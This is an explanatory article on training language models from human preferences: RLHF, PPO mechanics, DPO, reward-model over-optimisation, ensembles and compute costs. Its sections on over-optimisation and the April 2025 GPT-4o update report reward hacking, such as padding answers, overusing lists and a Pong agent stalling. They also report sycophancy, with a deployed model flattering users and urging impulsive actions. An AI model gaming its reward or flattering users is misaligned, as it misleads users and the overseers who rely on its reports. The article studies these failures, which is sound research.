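# Online RLHF and offline learning from rankings and written feedback: complexity, stability and safety

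## How language models are trained on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The technique suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, where a developer would struggle to state criteria for a funny answer but most readers can pick the funnier of two.

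During RLHF, the model keeps producing new answers and a scoring model grades them. In 2022 and 2023, researchers built offline methods that avoid this loop and train on a fixed set of ranked answers or answers with written critiques. Their advocates call these methods simpler and more stable than RLHF, but whether that is right depends a good deal on what "stable" means.

### Policies and probabilities

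A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer ends. In reinforcement learning terms this makes the model a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions: the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. Write x for the prompt and y for an answer of T tokens. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set it out, the policy π gives the whole answer the probability

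$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the answer as a whole has probability 0.18. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so in practice everyone works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

Training shifts these probabilities by changing the model's parameters. Pre-training raises the probability of whatever token comes next in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same on a much smaller set of example answers, so the model learns to imitate them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the training loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it pulls the model towards every example, including poor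 ones.

### The three stages

For example, a model might have to summarise a post from the Reddit data that Stiennon and colleagues used. In the post, a young man asks for tips for his first ever date, a cycling trip to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. Summary A reports a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B mentions that it is his first date and that they are cycling, adds that he is nervous and excited, and ends with "Thanks!"

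In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the team trained a pre-trained model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, drawn from a filtered set of about 123,000. The resulting model writes passable summaries, including summary A.

In the second stage, a labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks one, say B. The team fitted a reward model to tens of thousands of such choices. This model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). Training pushes the score of the preferred summary above that of the rejected one, and the gap between the scores represents the log odds that a labeller would choose the preferred summary (the Bradley-Terry model). Suppose B ends up with a score of 1.8 and A with 0.9.

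Stage three optimises the policy against those scores. The policy starts as the fine-tuned model and generates a new summary of a post, which the reward model scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, then makes high-scoring summaries more probable. The reward model stands in for the human labeller throughout this step because the policy generates far more answers than people could label. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used at most 60,000 human labels per task but had the policy generate two million answers.

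*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the recipe to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. The three stages used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts. Labellers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no such training. Developers can repeat stages two and three with comparisons of the newest policy's answers, though most of the InstructGPT comparisons used answers from the supervised models.

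### The objective

Stage three does not maximise the reward alone. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

E means an average, D is the collection of prompts, and y ~ π(·|x) means that the policy generated the answer y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from stage one. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref. It averages the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers generated by the policy. The result is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

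For a single answer the quantity to maximise is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The value of β partly determines which answers score highest after the penalty. Summary B has a reward of 1.8. If the policy has become about 400 times as likely to write it as the reference model is, the log-ratio is about 6. With β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news articles, the penalty is 0.6 and B scores 1.2. A plainer summary with a reward of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 1 scores higher, at 1.4. With β at 0.03, their setting for Reddit posts, B scores 1.62 and the plainer summary 1.47.

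Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few stock answers, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable on text far from that, so a policy trained to maximise them can gain reward while its answers get worse, a problem called over-optimisation. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it produced strings of repeated words.

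The objective also has an exact solution, which gives some feel for β:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 makes the better one e times as likely, or about 2.7 times. With a difference of 0.9, the gap between B and A, the factor is about 8,000. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which are too many to list, so RLHF approximates the solution by sampling.

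### Online, offline and on-policy

Online training samples new answers from the current policy and scores them. When PPO trains on the beach post, each pass generates a summary that may never have existed before. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, so the policy trains on summaries A and B and the label that B won, but not on any summaries it might write later.

Whether data are on-policy or off-policy depends on which model wrote the answers. Zhao and colleagues stress that this distinction is related to the online/offline one but not identical to it. Suppose the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and a developer now trains that same model on the stored pair. The training is offline, but the data are on-policy at the first update because the policy has not yet changed. After a few thousand updates, the policy differs from the model that wrote the summaries, so the same pair is off-policy.

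Iterative training falls between online and offline training. In each round, the developer samples new pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and trains on that batch. Training within a round is offline, but each new round uses data from the updated policy.

The older papers use "offline" differently. Ziegler and colleagues used it to mean that people labelled all the data before reinforcement learning began, while Stiennon and colleagues used it to mean labelling in large batches. In both cases, the policy still generated new answers during PPO training, so both count as online training of the policy. People also use "RLHF" for several overlapping approaches, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Lambert treats RLHF as one branch of preference fine-tuning and methods that learn directly from preference data as another.

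### From game clips to fixed datasets, 2017 to 2023

The present line of work started with games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and asked which looked better. With 700 comparisons, agents did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward, and with 900, a simulated robot learned to do backflips. The researchers also tried gathering all the comparisons at the start of training. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on indefinitely. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

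Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language in 2019 with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters. They also compared fresh labels with labels collected only on the original model's outputs. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh labels in 71% of comparisons according to the paper's introduction, and 64% according to its results table. On two simpler style tasks there was no real difference. They warned that results vary a lot between single runs. They also found the fully interleaved system very hard to operate, because a bug in the labelling, the reward model or the policy training broke the whole system. They recommended working in batches, as the 2020 summarisation project did.

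Other researchers wanted to use more of what a labeller knows. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) and *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) trained models on critiques written in ordinary language. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) then rearranged the exact solution above to obtain a classification loss that trains the policy on preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Many variants followed. But a year later, Google DeepMind researchers reported a clear advantage for online methods in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). Attention has since spread to verifiable rewards, where a check such as a software test replaces the learned reward model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) traces this development back to RLHF.

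### What a label, a ranking and a critique convey

In the beach post example, the label "B is better than A" is one bit of information. It doesn't show whether the labeller liked the detail about the first date, the extra length, or the "Thanks!" at the end, and a reward model could learn to reward any of these. Length is a confounder in practice. Stiennon and colleagues found that it explained about a third of the gap between their 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and its supervised counterpart.

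A labeller could rank two more summaries alongside A and B. Summary C, written by a person, calls the young man terrified, and summary D copies the opening sentences of the post. A labeller who ranks the four B, A, C, D has chosen one of 24 possible orders and supplied six pairs for little more reading. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine answers for this reason. But the pairs from a ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from each prompt together. Like single comparisons, rankings don't record why a labeller preferred one answer to another.

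A written critique can identify the faults in an answer and imply how to fix them, as in "Keep the bicycle, drop the thanks, and do not call him terrified when he says he is a bit scared." But a critique is not a number, so the learner needs a way to turn it into a training signal. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* gives the model its original answer and the critique, samples several rewrites, and fine-tunes the model on the one that best incorporates the critique.

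People often disagree about which output is better. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues chose the best of four summaries, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They suspected that written descriptions of faults would help, because two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

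### What "stable" and "safe" can mean

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the offline method as more stable to train, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call PPO notoriously unstable. Such claims treat three properties as one.

The most basic form of stability is that the run does not diverge: the loss stays finite and the model keeps producing readable text. A stricter form is that the run repeats across random seeds and reasonable settings. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference model, and for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance. A third form is that more training does not make the model worse, and even a smooth, perfectly repeatable run can lack it. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports good results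 with almost no tuning, which is evidence of stability across settings. It leaves open whether over-optimisation also occurs in its method, and raises the possibility that a slight late drop in its own results was an instance.

"Safe" is an even looser term, and four of its meanings matter here. Most people use it to describe how the finished model responds to harmful requests. Those responses depend heavily on what the labellers prioritised. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first during training, even for potentially harmful requests, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A model trained offline on the same labels would learn the same priorities.

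Safety can also mean resistance to attacks and bad data, whether from users who try to break the model's refusals or from careless or malicious labellers. Bad labels are harder to keep out of online training. By the time Ziegler and colleagues identified a poor labeller, they might already have trained the reward model on some of that person's work. With offline learning, a developer can inspect the fixed dataset before training.

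Safety can also mean that the model does not exploit the reward, as the Pong agent did with its endless rallies. The last meaning concerns what the model does during training. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent text, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit content that labellers were told to rate lowest. The team was asleep and found out after the run had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop the training.

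## The reward model and what happens when it is over-optimised

### From comparisons to a score

Most developers train reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, which makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so equal scores give a probability of one half. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labellers' actual choices:

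$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In the beach example, summary B scored 1.8 and summary A scored 0.9. The difference of 0.9 gives B a 71% chance of winning, so a label in favour of B produces a loss of 0.34, compared with 0.69 if the scores were equal. A label in favour of B widens the gap with a strength of one minus the predicted probability of that label, here 0.29. A label in favour of A produces a loss of 1.24 and narrows the gap with a strength of 0.71. If 71% of labellers choose B and 29% choose A, the two effects cancel and the gap stays at 0.9.

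The formula uses only the difference between the two summaries' scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.8 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this becomes a problem when a developer takes the minimum or median of several reward models' scores, since each model's scores may be shifted by a different constant. They added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

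### What the score leaves out

A gap of 0.9 can come from two very different groups of labellers. Everyone might slightly prefer B and waver, or 71% might firmly want the warmer summary and 29% the plainer one. The fitted gap is the same either way, and a policy trained on it will favour the majority's answer. Disagreement on this scale is normal, and neither the labels nor the score records the reasons for it.

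Reward models work tolerably well on familiar text. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seeds of pre-training and fine-tuning. The largest models predicted held-out summary preferences with 71.4% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation between models of under one percentage point. But when the models were used to pick the best of 16 newly sampled summaries, two models from different pre-training runs picked different ones more than half the time. The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning, as the models' rankings of the policy's answers became less correlated. Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave once a policy optimises against it.

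### How over-optimisation unfolds

The reward model's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. Each policy update makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether they score highly because they are good or because the error raises their score.

At first, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The share of the score gain that reflects true quality then equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real.

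Quality falls only if the reward model's errors change as the policy changes. Suppose longer answers were nearly always better in the training data. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy's answers grow longer and, for a while, better. Beyond the lengths in the data, extra words stop helping readers but still raise the score. By then the policy has used up most of the easy improvements, so padding is among the easiest ways left to gain reward. The proxy score (the reward model's own) keeps rising while true quality peaks and then declines. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

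### Measuring it with a "gold" model

Tracing that curve requires knowing the true quality of answers at many points in training, which would take a great many human labels. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as true quality. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team held back a tenth of the pairs and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

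They used PPO and also best-of-n sampling, which involves no policy training: the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets the initial climb, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain; each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently after its peak, returning to the starting quality at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it later predicted the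 result at n = 60,000 well.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000, below which the proxies barely beat chance. Using four times as many fresh comparisons gave clearly better results, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one.

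KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n−1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural) and choosing among 60,000 gives 10. PPO used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, and some of a policy's movement may have nothing to do with reward. KL divergence is therefore useful for tracking one method's progress, but not for comparing how hard two methods have optimised. When the team plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

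The design's obvious weakness is that the gold model is a neural network from the same family as the proxies and labels every pair without noise. People are less consistent, and they sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues say their set-up misses this second source of error. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) nevertheless finds the same general pattern across alignment methods and model sizes, including methods that train no separate reward model.

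### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, each possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the best achievable gain grows as

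$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only with the square root of log N. The authors conclude that the KL budget should grow in step with log M. A developer who collects a hundred times more comparisons can therefore raise the budget by only 4.6 nats. If this reasoning holds, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling on true reward by about a quarter.

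Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On noise-free labels, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a stored pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy. PPO uses KL divergence very differently, so their budgets in nats are not a reliable guide for a PPO run.

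### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a reward problem in a deployed product in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage. On 28 April it began rolling back the update, which took about a day.

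GPT-4o's training combined several reward signals, and their relative weights affected the result. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 1.2. The frank answer wins on the primary signal alone. If the two signals are averaged with equal weight, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.75, even though the primary scores have not changed.

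Several checks failed to stop the release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small live trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the user data. The live trial was a weak check for sycophancy because its metrics included the same thumbs ratings used in the reward. The company's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

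OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no reward curves, so outsiders cannot tell whether a shorter training run would have avoided the problem. The cause looks more like a gap between what people approve of in the moment and what serves them, an error that Gao and colleagues left out, than a reward model failing on unfamiliar text. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

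### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective is the standard defence against over-optimisation. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the size of the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings.

A strong enough penalty prevents the decline, but it also discourages improvements, because it applies to every departure from the reference model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which made the final policy markedly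 worse.

Early stopping avoids that drawback, but the developer has to know when to stop, and the proxy score cannot indicate this because it is still rising. The developer needs an independent judge, which is hard to find. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a prompted general-purpose model not trained on them. They detected more reward hacking with the general-purpose model.

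### Several reward models at once

If reward models err in different places, a developer can train several and penalise answers whose scores vary between them. Suppose five models give a bad answer scores of 2.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and all five give a decent answer 0.9. The bad answer has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.9. The decent answer scores higher if the developer uses the minimum, 0.9 to 0.4, or subtracts half the variance from the average, 0.9 to about 0.55.

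Coste and colleagues tested these rules with ensembles of five reward models. In best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, both cautious rules prevented over-optimisation. Under PPO they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of just 0.01 removed the rest with no notable loss of quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles helped, especially when the members came from separate pre-training runs. In one best-of-n summarisation test, summaries chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's 90% of the time, against 85.3% for those chosen by a single reward model. But all the members shared some faults. In the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers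 did. In another task, summaries doubled in length.

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) show why adding more models to an ensemble cannot eliminate this problem. They split each model's error into a part that all members share and a part of its own. Averaging J models divides the variance of the individual part by J but leaves the shared part unchanged. If the two parts have equal variance, averaging five models reduces error variance only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, and no ensemble, however large, can do better than two independent models. Disagreement between members doesn't reveal the shared part either. If every member overrates lists by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if lists really were that good, so detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

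### Refreshing the reward model

Fresh labels on the current policy's answers are one such source of evidence, because they let labellers mark down the policy's new habits and add those judgements to the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues calculated from their fitted curve that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add βd log k to the final gold score. They had to assume that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. By this formula, each extra round adds less than the one before.

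Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 and 160 million, all very small by current standards. They set the KL coefficient at 0.0001, so the penalty barely constrained the policy. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and ended below zero. When they reset the policy to the supervised model before each round, the gold score stayed positive in later rounds, even past 200 nats. Most of the methods they compared gained little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

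Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, although this takes more compute with every round. Wolf and colleagues also tried combining the reward models from successive rounds, but with the smaller reward models this brought no significant gain over using the latest one. One way they combined the models was by averaging their weights, which *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists among recent remedies.

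The supervised model was the most reliable starting policy for each round, though returning to it discards the previous round's policy training. Runs that continued from the latest policy could not recover after over-optimising a second time. Their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with an updated reward model.

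## What one step of PPO training computes and costs

PPO training uses four networks: the policy, the reward model, the frozen reference model and a critic. The critic learns alongside the policy to predict how much reward remains from each token onward.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work and provides the code and settings for complete runs. Each batch holds 512 answers, and the policy trains on every batch four times. A run ends after a million answers, or about 1,950 batches and 7,800 updates.

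### Sampling and scoring

The policy first generates one summary of up to 53 tokens for each prompt, and the program records the probability of each token as the policy samples it. The reward model then scores each summary at the end-of-text token, the only position where it was trained to give a meaningful score. A summary that reaches the length limit without that token has no valid score, so the program gives it a fixed reward of −1. Lambert explains that without such a rule, the reward model has to score cut-off answers unlike those in its training data, and its scores become unpredictable.

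Next, the program runs the reference model on the same summaries and spreads the KL penalty over the tokens. Every token receives its own share, and the last one also receives the score:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an earlier reproduction of the code that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019, gives a small example. The prompt is "usually" and the answer has three tokens, a comma, "he" and "would". The policy's log-probabilities for them differ from the reference model's by −0.33, −0.04 and +0.64. With a score of 0.4 and β at 0.15, the starting value in that code, the three rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. Their sum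 is 0.361, which equals the penalised reward for the whole answer. The first two are positive because the policy is now less likely than the reference model to generate those tokens.

### From rewards to advantages

The policy needs to know whether each token did better or worse than expected. The critic supplies the expectation: V_t is its prediction, before token t, of the reward from there to the end. The difference between what a token led to and that prediction is the token's advantage. Generalised advantage estimation, the standard method, first computes an error at each step and then adds up the errors from that step onward, with shrinking weights:

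$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

V is zero after the last token. The general formula also discounts later rewards, but nearly all RLHF code turns this off because the score applies to the answer as a whole.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.30 before the comma, 0.20 before "he" and 0.25 before "would". The errors are then −0.050, 0.056 and 0.055. With λ at 0, the comma gets an advantage of −0.050, purely because the critic's prediction fell after the comma. With λ at 1, it gets +0.061, the reward that followed minus the original prediction, so the two settings would push the policy in opposite directions.

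A low λ makes the advantage estimates depend more on the critic's accuracy, while a high λ adds more noise from the random sampling of later tokens. Huang and colleagues used 0.95, which gives advantages of 0.053, 0.108 and 0.055. Many programs then normalise the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so a token's positive advantage can become negative if it is below the mean.

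### The clipped policy update

Training on the same batch several times saves sampling, but after the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. PPO tracks the gap with a ratio for each token and maximises the average of a clipped objective:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad J_t = \min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

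The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is often set to 0.2. Take a token that had a probability of 0.20 when the policy drew it and has an advantage of +1. On the first pass the ratio is 1, and the update raises the token's probability, say to 0.22. The ratio is now 1.1, still within the range, so the second pass raises the probability again, to 0.26. The ratio is then 1.3, and the objective is the smaller of 1.3 and 1.2. Since 1.2 is a constant, this token contributes nothing to the remaining passes.

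With an advantage of −1, the objective stops pushing the token's probability down once it falls below 0.16. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved the probability the wrong way. If training on other tokens has raised this bad token's probability to 0.26, the unclipped term is −1.3 and the clipped term is −1.2. The objective uses the smaller value, −1.3, so the token still gets the full push back down.

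Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far a token's probability ratio can move. It removes the incentive to go further, but updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can push the ratio past the limit. Hugging Face found a largest ratio of 1.23, above the limit of 1.2, early in a run of OpenAI's original code. The limit also resets with each batch, so a token whose probability rises 20% in each of ten batches becomes about six times as probable. Only the KL penalty resists this gradual drift. If a developer takes one gradient step per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect.

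### Training the critic

The critic trains on the same batch. Its target for each token is G_t, the advantage (before normalisation) plus the critic's earlier prediction, which at λ = 1 is simply the reward that followed. PPO code often clips this loss too:

$$L_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\max\Big[(V_t - G_t)^2,\; \big(\text{clip}(V_t,\, V_t^{\text{old}}-\varepsilon,\, V_t^{\text{old}}+\varepsilon) - G_t\big)^2\Big]$$

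If the critic predicted 0.5 when the policy wrote the answer and the target is 1.5, the token stops contributing to the critic's gradient once the prediction rises above 0.7. At 0.9, for example, the clipped loss is the larger of the two, and it stays at 0.32 even if the prediction rises slightly.

Huang and colleagues initialized the critic as a copy of the reward model, which makes the policy's early updates more sensible. They added a tenth of the critic's loss to the policy's loss. After four passes over the batch, the program discards it and generates a new one with the updated policy.

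### Memory and computing time

Training a model in mixed precision with Adam, the usual optimiser, typically takes 16 bytes per parameter. The working weight and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and a more precise copy of the weight and Adam's two running averages take 4 each. A frozen model needs only its 2-byte weights. If PPO's four models have 7 billion parameters each, the policy and critic take 112 GB each and the reward and reference models 14 GB each, for a total of 252 GB. DPO with a reference model takes 126 GB, with 112 GB for the policy and 14 GB for the reference. PPO therefore needs at least four 80 GB GPUs, and DPO at least two.

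Both totals leave out the intermediate results stored to compute gradients, and the further space PPO needs while it generates responses. The PPO total is for four models of the same size, all kept in GPU memory. OpenAI's 2019 code added the critic to the policy as an extra output layer, which would cut that total to about 140 GB under the same conditions. For their 6.9-billion-parameter runs, Huang and colleagues moved the reward and reference models into the computers' ordinary memory, which frees GPU space but adds data transfers.

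The main drawback of generating the answers is the time it takes. A model can score a finished answer in one pass over all its tokens, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time. For a 1,000-token answer, the GPUs must read the policy's 14 GB of weights about 1,000 times, or about 14 TB in all. Generating many answers together shares those reads among them, but once the short answers finish, the hardware is underused until the longest one is done.

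As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about 2 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about 6. In the set-up of Huang and colleagues, generating, scoring, running the reference model and making the critic's first predictions together take 8 operations per parameter per token. Four training passes over both policy and critic take another 48. Generation therefore makes up under 4% of the arithmetic, but its share of the running time can be far higher because much of the hardware sits idle during generation.

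DPO takes about 8 operations per parameter for each token, a seventh as many as PPO. Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same task, in one pass over 92,858 pairs of answers. PPO processed more than five times as many answers, so it needed nearly 40 times as much arithmetic if the answers were of similar length.

Hugging Face reported GPU utilisation of around 30% in a summarisation run based on the 2019 code. The run took almost four days at $31.21 an hour, or about $3,000. Its post doesn't break down the idle time, so generation may not account for all of it.

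Generation takes even longer for reasoning models, which can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more per answer. Many developers now run generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs, so neither waits for the other. The policy then trains on answers from a slightly older version of itself. The generation and training software can also compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights, which introduces errors into the probability ratio that PPO uses.

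### Small choices in the code

Huang and colleagues list 25 implementation details, many of which don't appear in the formulas. Some are easy to get wrong. For instance, dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If a developer leaves it on, two runs of the same policy on the same text give different probabilities, so the ratio is not 1 even before the first update, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Another mistake is the common shortcut of using the end-of-text token as padding too. Training then ignores that token, and the model often doesn't learn to stop.

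After implementing these details, the team trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, each with four random seeds. They used one learning rate for all three stages of RLHF and did not search for a better one. Results improved with model size, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. This suggests that PPO can work without extensive tuning, though the team took most of the other settings from OpenAI's published work.

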